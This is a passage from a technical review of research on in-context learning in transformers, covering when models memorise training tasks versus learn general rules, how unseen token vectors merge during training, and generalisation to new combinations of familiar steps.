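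The agreement is qualitative. The estimates for memorising models unexpectedly stopped rising above 32 tasks, which may mean that these models had memorised incompletely. Above the threshold, no model reached the memorising solution, so Carroll and colleagues could not measure its complexity there. Taken literally, the cost formula implies that the memorising solution always replaces ridge regression eventually, yet the models above the threshold stayed near ridge regression. Carroll and colleagues do not settle why, but they list limited capacity, too little training, a loss of the network's ability to change, and the difference between Bayesian inference and gradient descent as possible reasons.

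### Predicting the mixture of the two solutions

A similar balance allows Wurgaft and colleagues to make numerical predictions. They call their approach rational analysis, a term from cognitive science for explaining behaviour as the best response to the data under limited resources. They describe a transformer's prediction as a weighted average,

$$p\,f_{\text{mem}}+(1-p)\,f_{\text{gen}},\qquad p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\eta}},$$

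where $f_{\text{mem}}$ and $f_{\text{gen}}$ are the memorising and generalising solutions. After $t$ training steps on $M$ tasks, and with some letters changed,

$$\eta=\gamma\,t^{1-a}\,\Delta L(M)-\ln 2\,\big(K_{\text{mem}}^{\,b}-K_{\text{gen}}^{\,b}\big).$$

$\Delta L$ is the difference between the two solutions' losses on the training tasks, and each $K$ is the length of the shortest program that computes the solution. No procedure can calculate this length exactly, so Wurgaft and colleagues estimated it by compressing each solution's code and data and taking the smallest file size. The memorising solution needs a list of all the training tasks, so its file grows with $M$.

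The exponent $1-a$ reflects their assumption that the loss falls as a power law, which makes evidence for the better-fitting solution build up more slowly than the number of steps. At first the complexity term dominates and $p$ is small. The solutions have equal weight at

$$t^*=\left[\frac{\ln 2\,\big(K_{\text{mem}}^{\,b}-K_{\text{gen}}^{\,b}\big)}{\gamma\,\Delta L(M)}\right]^{1/(1-a)}.$$

If $a$ were 0.5, halving the difference in loss would make this point come four times as late. With more tasks, the numerator grows and $\Delta L$ shrinks, so the delay grows faster than the number of tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues confirmed this in the urn experiments, although the last two measured switches came later than predicted.

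The formula's only fitted parameters were $a$, $b$ and $\gamma$, estimated from model outputs in 11 training runs. In linear regression, the formula explained 97% of the variation in the transformers' predictions on average. The predicted $p$ correlated at 0.99 with the models' measured position between the two solutions. Wider feedforward layers made the models memorise more, and the fitted complexity exponent $b$ fell accordingly.

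This account is the most precise, and it works across regression, classification and the urn task. But the formula was fitted to prompts from the training tasks, so it does not directly test the loss of accuracy on unseen ones. The size of a compressed file is also only a rough measure of how hard a solution is for a transformer to learn. And because the formula mixes two solutions chosen in advance, it cannot reveal a third kind of behaviour between them.

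### Two thresholds for Markov chains

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, published in April 2026, finds that speed and capacity both play a role. It studies two-layer transformers trained on sequences from $K$ Markov chains with ten states each. The general rule counts which states followed earlier occurrences of the current state in the prompt. The memorising solution identifies which of the $K$ chains produced the prompt and recalls that chain's transition probabilities.

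All models begin by using only how often each state occurs. What they learn next depends on $K$.

| Number of chains | Course of training |
|---|---|
| Below about 94 | memorises without first learning the general rule |
| About 94 to 7,000 | learns the general rule, then memorises |
| Above about 7,000 | keeps the general rule, according to an extrapolation |

A race between learning the general rule and memorising the chains determines the lower threshold. The general rule takes about the same number of steps to learn however many chains there are, while memorising takes longer with more chains. The study tested this by changing the speed of each. Slowing learning in only the part of the first attention layer that the general rule needs roughly doubled the threshold. Telling the later layers which chain had produced the prompt made memorising faster and raised the threshold about tenfold.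 With 94 chains, each of 64 runs with different starting weights either learned the general rule early or did not learn it within 50,000 steps. The interventions are strong evidence for the race because the first left the architecture and the data unchanged.

The general rule uses an induction head, a two-layer circuit. Its first layer attaches the preceding state to each position, and its second layer finds the positions that follow earlier occurrences of the current state. The memorising solution instead condenses the whole prompt into a task vector, a list of numbers that identifies the chain. When the researchers replaced one prompt's task vector with another's, the model predicted using the probabilities of the second prompt's chain.

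The upper threshold appears to come from limited capacity. As $K$ increased, the time between learning the general rule and starting to memorise grew approximately as

$$(7000-K)^{-2}.$$

Ignoring an offset in the fit, the fitted delay is 16 times as long at 6,000 chains as at 3,000, and infinite at 7,000. Partial memorisation gives a second estimate of this limit. The fraction of chains that a model would eventually memorise declined beyond about 256 chains, and a straight line through the values reached zero at about 5,000. Between about 256 and 5,000 chains, a model can recall some of its training chains and still need the general rule for the others.

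In a reduced model that kept only the memorising circuit, the maximum number of chains the model could memorise was limited mainly by how well it retrieved the right table, not by how well it recognised the chain. Lengthening the task vector raised this maximum roughly exponentially until the vector had about 100 numbers, one for each transition. Removing a hidden layer from the part that turns task vectors into predictions cut the maximum by a factor of ten, while adding a layer to the part that builds the vectors had little effect.

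Both estimates of the upper threshold are extrapolations. In training runs of limited length, a delay that became infinite at 7,000 chains would be hard to distinguish from a very long one. The explanation also fits regression only partly, since widening Raventós and colleagues' main model did not visibly raise its threshold.

### Overfitting prompts without memorising tasks

Bai and Huang's exactly solvable linear attention layer (November 2026) also has a memorising and a generalising phase, but it memorises a fixed set of prompts rather than a set of tasks. With 10 input dimensions, the layer has 110 relevant weights, so it can fit 10 prompts almost perfectly without learning anything that applies to other prompts.

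With 10 training prompts of 100 examples each, the training loss fell close to zero while the test loss rose from the start. The weights began at zero, so the rising test loss means the trained layer did worse on new prompts than a layer that always answers zero. With 100 prompts, both losses fell steadily. The exact solution matched the simulations in both cases. Bai and Huang measured progress towards the general rule by comparing the learned weight matrix with the identity matrix, which solves the problem when prompts are long. The learned matrix got closer to the identity matrix as they added prompts.

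Neither run shows transience. Transience could still occur under the equations, because some combinations of weights settle later than others, and a later one can bring back error that an earlier one removed. But if that happened, the layer would be fitting chance features of particular prompts rather than switching to the memorising solution.

### Is generalisation only unfinished memorisation?

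The sharpest disagreement is over whether every transformer that generalises would memorise its training tasks if it trained for long enough.

In Raventós and colleagues' small model, the law for the turning points broke down above $2^{10}$ tasks. They take this as a sign that training works in a fundamentally different way above the threshold. If larger task sets only slowed memorising, one would expect the law to keep holding.

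Turnbull and Simon describe generalisation as underfitting, meaning that a model that generalises has not finished learning the memorising solution and would with enough training. Wurgaft and colleagues also dispute that models trained on many tasks only move closer to the generalising solution. In their urn experiments, even these models drifted slowly towards memorising.

That drift does not quite contradict the regression result, because the two groups measure different things. Raventós and colleagues track the distance to ridge regression itself. Wurgaft and colleagues track a model's relative position, which is 0 at the generalising solution and 1 at the memorising one:

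$$\frac12\left(1+\frac{d_{\text{gen}}-d_{\text{mem}}}{D}\right).$$

Here $d_{\text{gen}}$ and $d_{\text{mem}}$ are the model's distances to the generalising and memorising solutions, and $D$ is the distance between those solutions. Suppose $D=0.05$ and training reduces $d_{\text{gen}}$ from 0.10 to 0.05 and $d_{\text{mem}}$ from 0.12 to 0.06. The relative position then rises from 0.3 to 0.4, a move towards memorising, although the model has halved its distance to the generalising solution. A model that is still becoming more accurate overall can therefore get closer to the generalising solution while its relative position shifts towards memorising.

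The break in the law is not decisive either, because the other studies show that the delay can grow very unevenly with the number of tasks. In the fit for Markov chains, again leaving out the offset, the delay grows by only 17% from 500 to 1,000 chains but 16-fold from 3,000 to 6,000. In such a case, a power law fitted to small task sets would fail well before memorising became impossible. The exponents in the different studies also describe different events. Raventós and colleagues' 0.47 concerns the closest approach to ridge regression, and Nguyen and Reddy's 0.7 concerns how long a feedforward network takes to memorise on its own. Wurgaft and colleagues' faster-than-proportional growth concerns the moment when the two solutions have equal weight.

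The accounts make different predictions for a model that generalises and then trains for much longer.

| Account | With much longer training | What could change the outcome at a fixed number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Raventós and colleagues | stays near ridge regression above the threshold | model size, weight decay |
| Turnbull and Simon | memorises eventually | how far the tasks' higher-order statistics are from Gaussian |
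| Wurgaft and colleagues | memorises unless the two losses are practically equal | difference in loss, complexity, width |
| Nguyen and Reddy | keeps the rule unless a penalty weakens attention | penalty on the attention weights |
| *Distinct mechanisms* | memorises below the upper threshold only | task vector size, depth of the later layers |

Turnbull and Simon's transformer experiment is relevant to the last column. Their models kept the general rule for longer when the 256 training tasks were closer to Gaussian, which is hard to explain if file size is the measure of complexity. The more Gaussian sets consisted of 128 tasks and their opposites, so listing half the tasks is enough to describe them. By that measure, memorising should have started sooner for these sets, but it started later. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula could still fit this result if the difference in loss was also much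 smaller for these sets.

The experiment does not show what happens above the threshold, because 256 random tasks are few enough for that transformer to memorise. The simplest extension would be to train a model just above its threshold for many times longer, at a constant learning rate, and record its distances to both solutions. If the model eventually moved away from ridge regression, the underfitting account would be right for that number of tasks. Otherwise the result would be inconclusive, because the run might still have been too short.

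One way to avoid this problem would be to first train a transformer to copy the outputs of the memorising solution for, say, $2^{13}$ tasks, which is above the small model's threshold, and then continue with ordinary training. If the network could not learn to copy them, limited capacity would probably explain why models of this size keep the general rule. If it copied them and then moved towards ridge regression, gradient descent would be favouring the general rule despite its higher loss, as Raventós and colleagues suspect. If it copied them and stayed there, the memorising solution would be both possible and stable, and ordinary training would not have reached it. Repeating the test with more Gaussian tasks would then show whether the tasks' higher-order statistics determine how long training takes to reach that solution.

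## Unseen words and input features

In almost all the experiments so far, the test prompts contained the same kinds of input as the training prompts, and only the rule was new. A prompt can also contain a word or an input feature that never occurred in training, and a model may then fail even if it has learned the rule.

As derived earlier, the response of linear attention to an unseen task direction either receives no gradient or decays towards zero. A word absent from training, however, can receive a substantial gradient at every step.

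### Recognising a new symbol and producing one

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token has an input vector, which represents it when it occurs in the text, and an output vector, which the model uses to score it as a possible next token. Many models use the same vector for both, which is called tying.

Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2023), in *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, studied tasks in which only the relations between symbols matter. In one of them, the program "a=1; b=-1; print(a)" has the label $+1$, and the same program ending in "print(b)" has the label $-1$. The variable names change from one training program to the next, and the test programs use names that never occurred. For a wide one-layer transformer in which only the last layer learns, they proved that the error on new names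 is, with high probability, at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{N}}+\sqrt{\frac1\rho}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of training examples, $\delta$ is a small allowed probability of failure, and $\rho$ measures the diversity of names. If there are $m$ equally likely names and each program uses two, then $\rho=m/2$, so quadrupling the number of names halves the second term.

Fully connected networks provably fail at tasks such as deciding whether two symbols are equal when the symbols did not appear in training. For example, the new string CC shares no symbol with the training strings AA and AB, so a method that only counts matching positions finds it equally similar to both. A transformer also compares the symbols within a string.

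How well a model generalises depends on more than the number of names. *When Symbol Names Should Not Matter* (Guan and Bradic, 2026) analyses overlaps, where training examples share names by chance. With 100 names, about 4% of pairs of two-variable programs share at least one name, which can make unrelated programs look similar to the model. Models trained on two sets with the same name frequencies and number of overlaps can still generalise differently, depending on which examples the overlaps connect.

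In these tasks the answer is a fixed label. Boix-Adserà and colleagues found that transformers do much worse when the answer is a new symbol, even if the task is just to copy a single token. Training on tokens A, B and C changes the copying weights only along the directions of their vectors. When the vectors have many dimensions, the vector of a new token D is nearly orthogonal to all of them, so the error on D hardly changes at the start of training.

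Adding a trainable multiple of the identity matrix, $bI$, to the weights that carry information through each attention head solved the problem of copying unseen tokens. All tokens share the number $b$, so learning to copy a training token A also improves the copying of an unseen token D. In a GPT-2 model, this change and a similar one for comparing tokens added only 288 weights.

### How unseen tokens become indistinguishable

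The proof about copying concerns the start of training. *To See the Unseen* (Lazić, Fowl and colleagues, April 2026) describes a further problem that develops during training and matters when a prompt contains several new symbols.

Let $h$ be the vector that the network computes from a prompt, and let $o_i$ be the output vector of token $i$. The model assigns this token the probability

$$p_i=\frac{e^{o_i\cdot h}}{\sum_k e^{o_k\cdot h}}.$$

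The loss is $-\log p_y$ for the correct token $y$, averaged over the training examples, plus a weight-decay penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert o_k\rVert^2$ for every token $k$. Its gradient with respect to $o_i$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p_i-\mathbf 1[i=y])\,h\big]+\lambda o_i,$$

where $\mathbf 1[i=y]$ is 1 if token $i$ is the correct answer and 0 otherwise. For a token that is never the correct answer, a step of gradient descent is therefore

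$$o_i\leftarrow(1-\eta\lambda)\,o_i-\eta\,\mathbb{E}[p_i h].$$

For every unseen token, the last term pushes the vector away from the training values of $h$, which lowers the token's probability.

For two unseen tokens $i$ and $j$, let $D=o_j-o_i$. Subtracting their updates gives

$$D\leftarrow(1-\eta\lambda)\,D-\eta\,\mathbb{E}[(p_j-p_i)\,h].$$

By the mean value theorem, $p_j-p_i=\tilde p\,(h\cdot D)$ for some $\tilde p$ between the two probabilities. If $h$ is never longer than $r$ and neither token's probability exceeds $p$ on any training example, the length of $D$ after the step is at most

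$$(1-\eta\lambda+\eta r^2p)\,\lVert D\rVert.$$

Lazić and colleagues prove in a lemma that the vectors move closer together once $r^2p<\lambda$, that is, once the model fits the data well enough to give unseen tokens very low probabilities. Layer normalisation, which rescales a network's internal vectors, keeps $h$ bounded.

With small steps, the softmax term can only help bring the two vectors together. If $o_j$ has the higher score on an example, $p_j$ is also higher, so token $j$ receives the stronger downward push. The lemma is conservative because it allows for the softmax term working against weight decay.

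For example, suppose that $h=(1,0,0)$ on every training example and that the vocabulary has three tokens. The output vector of the correct token starts at zero, and those of the two unseen tokens start at $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$. Under gradient flow, the unseen vectors become $(-c,k,0)$ and $(-c,0,k)$, with

$$\dot c=\frac{1}{e^{3c}+2}-\lambda c,\qquad k=e^{-\lambda t}.$$

The fraction is the probability of each unseen token. The table compares training with and without weight decay. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and is 1 if the directions are identical.

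| Training time | Cosine similarity, $\lambda=0$ | Distance, $\lambda=0$ | Cosine similarity, $\lambda=0.001$ | Distance, $\lambda=0.001$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.41 | 0 | 1.41 |
| 1,000 | 0.88 | 1.41 | 0.97 | 0.52 |
| 5,000 | 0.91 | 1.41 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

Without weight decay, the shared push adds the same component to both vectors, which turns them in the same direction, but the difference between them remains. Weight decay removes this difference. At time 5,000, no $h$ of length one can make either unseen token more than about 1% more probable than the other. The probability of each unseen token levels off at 0.002, twice the value of $\lambda$, so the lemma's condition never holds in this example, but the vectors still merge.

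Lazić and colleagues proved their lemma for ordinary gradient descent, but transformers usually train with variants of Adam. In experiments with AdamW, one such variant, the unseen tokens were also much more similar to each other than the seen ones, even without weight decay. Kar (2026) suggests a reason in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*. The updates to an unseen token shrink as its probability falls under ordinary gradient descent, but not under sign descent, which makes every step the same size. Adam divides each step by the recent size of the gradient, so it also counteracts the shrinking. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025) likewise found in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* that Adam enlarges the updates of rare tokens, which shifts the average vector of the vocabulary.

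### Logic problems with new symbols

Lazić and colleagues trained 10-layer transformers on logic problems. Given rules such as "If A then B" and facts such as "A", the model has to decide whether a statement is true. It writes out its reasoning step by step before it answers, so it has to copy symbols from the problem. Each problem had up to 20 symbols and 40 rules. The researchers drew the training symbols from sets of 150, 600, 2,400 or 9,600 tokens and kept 100 other tokens for testing.

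All models did well on familiar symbols. The standard transformer failed when even one symbol was new, because it had learned during training not to produce unseen tokens. It left the new symbol out of its reasoning or replaced it with a familiar one, and most of its wrong answers were "no".

The researchers then added copy attention, a set of attention heads that pass the prompt's token vectors directly to the output. They combined this with three ways of preventing the vectors from merging. One of these, which *Dual Process Learning* (2024) introduced as temporary forgetting, resets the vectors to random values only early in training.

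| Token vectors | Standard transformer | With copy attention |
|---|---|---|
| Trained normally | fails | handles one new symbol after training on 9,600, but fails if all are new |
| Frozen at random starting values | generalises | generalises, with higher accuracy or fewer training symbols |
| Reset every 100 steps throughout | generalises with enough training symbols | generalises |
| Reset every 100 steps for the first 10,000 steps | fails once the resets stop | generalises, except with 150 training symbols |

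With normally trained vectors and copy attention, the models trained on 600 and 2,400 symbols could handle one new symbol early in training but lost this ability later. The same transience appears in regression when there are too few training tasks.

When all the symbols were new, copy attention failed with trained vectors and worked with frozen ones. The architecture and data were the same, so this is good evidence that the trained vectors caused the failure. But after temporary forgetting, the model with copy attention could still tell the symbols apart even though the unseen vectors had merged again, reaching a cosine similarity of about 0.9. Lazić and colleagues think its attention had become sharp enough to pick up the small remaining differences. They could not explain why freezing or resetting only the vectors of the logic symbols worked less well than freezing or resetting those of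 the whole vocabulary.

Small transformers with frozen token vectors had a considerably higher loss on ordinary web text than those with trainable ones. *Names Don't Matter* (Işık and Li, 2026) avoids using separate vectors for interchangeable symbols. Its transformer processes one copy of the input for each of these symbols, with one marker at that symbol's positions and a different marker at the positions of all the others. The same weights process every copy, so renaming the symbols only reorders the copies. Users can add symbols after training, but someone must specify in advance which symbols are interchangeable.

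A new name in real text usually consists of several familiar tokens, whose vectors have not merged. Lazić and colleagues found that models trained on names of up to $n$ tokens handled new names of those lengths well but did worse on names with $n+1$ tokens, which they sometimes cut short.

### Unused tokens in language models

Some language models contain tokens that never occurred in training. Gemma 3, a family of open-weight models from Google, has 99 tokens reserved for later use. Lazić and colleagues compared the vectors of these tokens with those of 100 ordinary tokens in the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3.

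| Gemma 3 model | Average cosine similarity, unused tokens | Average cosine similarity, ordinary tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.78 | 0.09 |
| 4B | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| 12B | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| 27B | 0.24 | 0.01 |

When fine-tuned on logic problems, the 1B model reached 90% accuracy in under 500 steps with letters or English adjectives as symbols, but needed about 5,000 steps with the unused tokens. The delay may be due to the merged vectors, or to the model having already seen letters and adjectives many times. Replacing the unused tokens' vectors with random ones before fine-tuning would separate these explanations.

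### Output words that were never answers

A model can fail on new answers even when its token vectors are fixed and distinct. *One-Layer Transformers are Provably Optimal for In-context Reasoning and Distributional Association Learning* (Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang, 2025) studies sentences in which an output word follows a trigger word. The trigger appears again at the end, and the model has to recall the output word. The test used output words that had never been the answer in training.

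A one-layer transformer can solve this task by attending to the position after the earlier trigger and copying the word it finds there. The researchers built models whose weight matrices already had the right form for this, so that training only had to set a few numbers, such as the strength of the attention. With one trigger and no noise, after $t$ steps such a model assigns an unseen output word a probability of at least

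$$\frac{e^{\eta t}}{e^{\eta t}+V-1},$$

where $V$ is the size of the vocabulary. With 60 words and a learning rate of 0.1, this exceeds one half after 41 steps.

They compared 13 models with linear, softmax or ReLU attention, using five triggers and four output words.

| What training could change | Models | Zero training loss without noise | Success on unseen output words |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three weight matrices | 6 | 4 | 0 |
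| The attention matrix only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A few numbers within matrices of the right form | 6 | 4 | 6 |

The unrestricted models could also represent the general rule, and four of them reached zero training loss, but their loss on unseen output words kept growing during training. Being able to represent the general rule was not enough, because another rule also fit the training data perfectly. In the training sentences, the four output words appeared only after the trigger, so a model could search for whichever of the four was present. Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang also proved that gradient descent can fail to find the intended attention matrix even if everything else has the right form. In the case they constructed, the trained matrix had a cosine similarity of only 0.58 with the intended one.

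### Input features that were never in training

In *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning* (September 2026), Deng, Lin and colleagues studied linear regression with new inputs. The tasks $w$ come from the same Gaussian distribution in training and testing, and only the inputs change. Training inputs are drawn from $K$ orthonormal vectors $v_1,\dots,v_K$, called features, and test inputs from another orthonormal set, $u_1,\dots,u_K$. Each prompt contains every feature in its set equally often, so the model only has to find the examples with the same feature as the query and return their output.

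The model is a single softmax attention layer with a trainable matrix $Q$. When the query is $u$, the layer gives examples with the same feature the score $\alpha_u=u^\top Qu$ and examples with a different feature $u'$ the score $\beta_{u',u}=u'^\top Qu$. The share of attention on the correct examples is

$$\frac{e^{\alpha_u}}{e^{\alpha_u}+\sum_{u'\neq u}e^{\beta_{u',u}}}.$$

Training raises $\alpha$ and lowers $\beta$ for the training features. Deng and colleagues derive the scores that result for new ones:

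$$\alpha_u=a\big[\lVert Pu\rVert^2-(u\cdot\bar v)^2\big],\qquad \beta_{u',u}=a\big[u'\cdot Pu-(u\cdot\bar v)(u'\cdot\bar v)\big].$$

Here $Pu$ is the part of $u$ inside the span of the training features, $\bar v=(v_1+\dots+v_K)/\sqrt K$ is their mean direction, and $a$ is a positive number that grows during training.

Both parts of the formula follow from the gradient. No training input has a component outside the span, so $Q$ receives no gradient there. It also receives none along $\bar v$, because a change in that direction adds the same amount to every score, which leaves the softmax unchanged. Since $Q$ starts at zero, it stays at zero in these directions.

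The table applies the formula to four features, each tilted out of the training span by the same angle into its own new direction. It uses $a=3.07$, which corresponds to the stopping point in Deng and colleagues' simulation. The errors are for noise-free outputs with variance 1.

| Angle from the training span | Attention on the correct examples | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.88 | 0.02 |
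| 30° | 0.77 | 0.07 |
| 45° | 0.61 | 0.21 |
| 60° | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| 90° | 0.25 | 0.75 |

At 90°, all the scores are zero, so the layer averages all the outputs in the prompt and does no better than picking a feature at random.

The layer can fail in the same way within the span. Suppose the new features are

$$\tfrac12(1,1,1,1),\quad\tfrac12(1,1,-1,-1),\quad\tfrac12(1,-1,1,-1),\quad\tfrac12(1,-1,-1,1),$$

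written in terms of the four training features. They span exactly the same space. When the query is any of the last three, the layer is as accurate as on its training features. But the vector $\tfrac12(1,1,1,1)$ is the mean direction $\bar v$, so as a query it gives every example a score of zero, and the error is again 0.75. Covering the span is therefore not enough for inputs in this layer, whereas for tasks in linear attention it was enough if the prompts were long.

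The theory covers only one layer. But in small standard transformers, the error rose steadily for some rotations of the features and rose and then fell for others, as the formula predicts. Deng and colleagues found the same two patterns in BERT, an older language model, when they rotated 256 of the 768 dimensions of its internal vectors before the last layer. The BERT test used ordinary classification without examples in the prompt, so it supports the geometry but provides little evidence about in-context learning.

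### Three effects of training on absent items

| Effect on the absent item | Example | State after long training |
|---|---|---|
| No gradient | attention scores for features outside the training span | keeps its starting value |
| Decay | separate input vectors of unused tokens, with weight decay | shrinks to zero |
| Shared push with decay | output vectors of unused tokens | becomes the same as those of other unused tokens |

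A parameter that receives no gradient keeps its starting value. Attention scores that start at zero are therefore useless for new features. Random token vectors are useful without training because they already differ from one another, which is why freezing them helped in the logic experiments.

Decay and the shared push both bring vectors closer together, but only the push changes the angle between them. If two orthogonal vectors shrink at the same rate, they stay orthogonal, and layer normalisation can in principle restore their length. The shared push turns both vectors toward a common direction, which normalisation cannot undo.

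Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, searched existing language models for barely trained tokens, which can make a model produce garbled text. In models with separate input and output vectors, they looked for unusually short input vectors, because weight decay shrinks an unused token's input vector and nothing else changes it. In models that use the same vectors for input and output, they looked for vectors that pointed in the same direction as those of known unused tokens. They then checked the candidates by prompting the models to repeat them, and typically confirmed between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary as undertrained.

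## New tasks built from familiar steps

Some tasks are new only in how they combine familiar steps. A model may have been trained to translate from English to French, from French to German and from German to Italian, but never to do all three in a row. A small training set can include every step, but the number of combinations grows too fast for any training set to include them all.

### Counting parts instead of tasks

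Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure*, describe a task as a sequence of $T$ steps with $D$ options for each step, which makes $D^T$ possible tasks. They prove that a suitable learner can handle the whole family after training on

$$M\ge D\ln(100\,DT)$$

tasks drawn uniformly at random. The learner then misidentifies a new task with a probability of at most 2%, given unlimited examples of each training task and enough examples in the prompt.

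The proof first bounds the number of tasks needed for every option to appear at every step. A random task has a given option at a given step with probability $1/D$, so $M$ tasks all miss it with probability $(1-1/D)^M$. There are $DT$ combinations of option and step, so the probability that at least one is missing is at most $DT\,e^{-M/D}$. This bound equals 1% when $M=D\ln(100\,DT)$.

With ten options and three steps, there are 1,000 tasks but only 30 combinations of option and step. The formula gives 81 training tasks. The probability that none of the 81 includes a given combination is $0.9^{81}\approx0.0002$, so the probability that at least one of the 30 is missing is at most 0.6%. Doubling the number of steps to six increases the number of tasks to a million, but increases the number of training tasks given by the formula only to 87.

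In the rest of the proof, the learner identifies a new task one step at a time. It compares the known options for the first step with the prompt's examples, keeps the one that fits, and moves on to the next step. This works only if the examples show the output of every step. The learner is a statistical procedure that is given in advance how tasks divide into steps. The theorem therefore shows that the training tasks contain enough information to identify a new task, but not that gradient descent leads a transformer to use that information.

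### Parity with and without intermediate steps

Abedsoltan and colleagues tested transformers on sparse parity. Each task has a hidden set of $k$ positions in a string of $d$ bits. The answer is 1 if an odd number of the bits at those positions are 1, and 0 otherwise. With $d=10$ and $k=2$ there are 45 tasks, and they trained the transformers on some and tested them on others.

When the examples gave only the final answer, the transformers did barely better than guessing on held-out tasks, however many tasks they had trained on. They succeeded when the examples also gave the running parity after each hidden position. For the string 10110 with hidden positions 1, 3 and 4, the running parities are 1, 0 and 1. Writing out intermediate steps like this is called chain of thought.

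Without the steps, each task is a single step with 45 options, so the theorem offers no saving. The vector picture gives the same result. If we write the answers as $+1$ and $-1$, the product of two different parities averages zero over random strings, so the parities are orthogonal and a held-out parity lies outside the span of the others. With the steps written out, the model only has to find which of the $d$ bits comes next.

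Without intermediate steps, the transformers also struggled with new strings even on the tasks they were trained on as the number of tasks grew; they had not learned to infer a parity from plain examples.

Abedsoltan and colleagues measured how many training tasks a GPT-2 model with three layers and one attention head needed to solve new tasks, using 40 examples per prompt. For strings of 15 bits, about 122 training tasks were enough for over 95% accuracy on held-out tasks, even as the number of possible tasks rose from 455 with three hidden positions to 6,435 with seven. With three hidden positions and strings of 10, 15 or 20 bits, the number of training tasks needed grew roughly as $d\ln d$, where $d$ is the string length, though three lengths are too few to establish the law precisely. A simple classifier could also identify the current hidden position from the model's internal vectors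 with 91% to 100% accuracy, as expected if the model identifies each step separately.

A set of 122 tasks cannot reliably cover every option at every step. If the hidden positions are always listed in increasing order, as in the researchers' examples, bit 9 can come first in only one of the 6,435 tasks, and a random training set would almost always miss it. Missing such rare options hardly affects the average accuracy because they are just as rare among the test tasks.

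### Arithmetic and translation

The same approach worked for arithmetic. Each task combined a row of bits from left to right by adding or multiplying, as in $((b_1+b_2)\times b_3)+b_4$. With two options per step, the family contained $2^{25}$ tasks, or about 33 million, and training on a few hundred was enough to generalise to the family. The number of training tasks needed grew in proportion to $D\ln(DT)$, as predicted. But the theorem's figure for this family is 18 tasks, so it predicts the growth better than the number of tasks needed.

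In the translation experiment, the model translated a word through a chain of languages, for example from *butterfly* to *papillon* to *Schmetterling* and back to *papillon*. A few hundred training tasks were enough for the model to handle a family of about a million. The number of training tasks needed grew with the number of languages as predicted, but it grew in proportion to the number of steps rather than to the logarithm of that number, as the theory had predicted. Abedsoltan and colleagues suspect that this is because errors accumulate. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes ten steps without a mistake only about 90% of the time.

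### Missing parts and missing pairs

These results are for training tasks drawn at random. Abedsoltan and colleagues also removed particular tasks from the 120 parities with ten bits and three hidden positions.

| Removed from training | Tasks removed | Accuracy on the removed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Every task with bit 5 as its second hidden position | 20 | 45.6% |
| Every task that contains both bit 4 and bit 6 | 8 | 96.2% |

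The transformer's accuracy of 45.6% is no better than guessing, even though other training tasks still used bit 5 as the first or third hidden position. The transformer had apparently learned what to do with bit 5 separately for each step. It did well on a new pair because other tasks had used both bits at the right steps.

Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, changed the coverage gradually. Their prompts name the functions to apply, such as sorting letters and then keeping only the vowels, so the model does not have to infer the task from examples. Accuracy fell steadily as the functions' positions in the test sequences differed more from those in training, even for models that wrote out every step. When the functions were random lookup tables, changing which functions followed each other reduced accuracy only slightly unless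 the change was extreme. Models that wrote out their steps were less sensitive to position if they encoded the distances between tokens instead of absolute positions. Whether a part is new to a model therefore depends on the architecture as well as the data.

Models trained only on final outputs had 0% accuracy on new sequences of lookup tables at every length from two to six. They seemed to do much better on sequences of ordinary string functions, but many of those sequences compute the same thing. For example, picking the most frequent letter in a word gives the same result whether or not the letters are sorted first. When Pruthi and colleagues kept equivalent sequences from appearing in both the training and test sets, accuracy was 4%, compared with 70% when every test sequence had an equivalent in training. A held-out sequence is therefore a poor test of generalisation if the model has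 already learned the same function from another sequence.

According to *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, more data and larger models can also lead transformers to generalise across combinations, but again only if training covers enough of the task space.

### Showing the parts in the prompt

In the parity experiments, the model learned the parts in training, and the prompt showed only complete tasks. Lee, Lampinen and colleagues (2025), in *Distinct Computations Emerge From Compositional Curricula in In-Context Learning*, put examples of the parts into the prompt as well. Their composed function was

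$$b^{\,a^x}\bmod 59,$$

which means taking the remainder after division by 59. For $a=2$, $b=6$ and $x=3$, the inner part gives $2^3=8$, and $6^8$ leaves a remainder of 4. They trained 8-layer transformers on 80% of the pairs $(a,b)$ and tested them on the rest. Every single value of $a$ and $b$ occurred in training.

A typical prompt had ten examples of $a^x$, ten of $b^x$ and then four of the composed function. For comparison, other models received 24 examples of the composed function, with the simple functions only in separate prompts. On the first composed question, before any example of the composed function, the comparison models could only guess, and the models given the simple functions in the same prompt made far fewer errors. These models also made fewer errors later on, while the comparison models' error rate levelled off at a higher value.

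To check that the models used the parts, Lee and colleagues showed them examples of one pair $(a,b)$, then composed questions from another. Models trained with four or eight composed examples per prompt failed and did not improve as more examples appeared. Models trained with 16 composed examples, and only four of each part, improved slightly. These models seemed to combine the parts on the first question and then rely more on the composed examples. In models trained with few composed examples, a classifier could recover both $b$ and the inner result from the middle layers throughout the composed questions, but this is only correlational evidence of how the models calculate.

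Examples of the separate steps can also make models worse at combining them. In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 12 open language models prompts in which one symbol meant replacing words with their opposites and another meant swapping their order. The models had to do both, turning *Rich Humble* into *Proud Poor*. More examples of the combined task helped, but more examples of the separate steps usually lowered accuracy, because the models often performed only one of the two.

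The results probably differ because Lee and colleagues trained their models on prompts with examples in a fixed order, which revealed the role of each example. Liu and colleagues shuffled the examples, and the language models had no such training. Labelling each example with its step raised average accuracy in 11 of the 12 models, in one case from 71% to 88%. The tests did not include the strongest models of the time.

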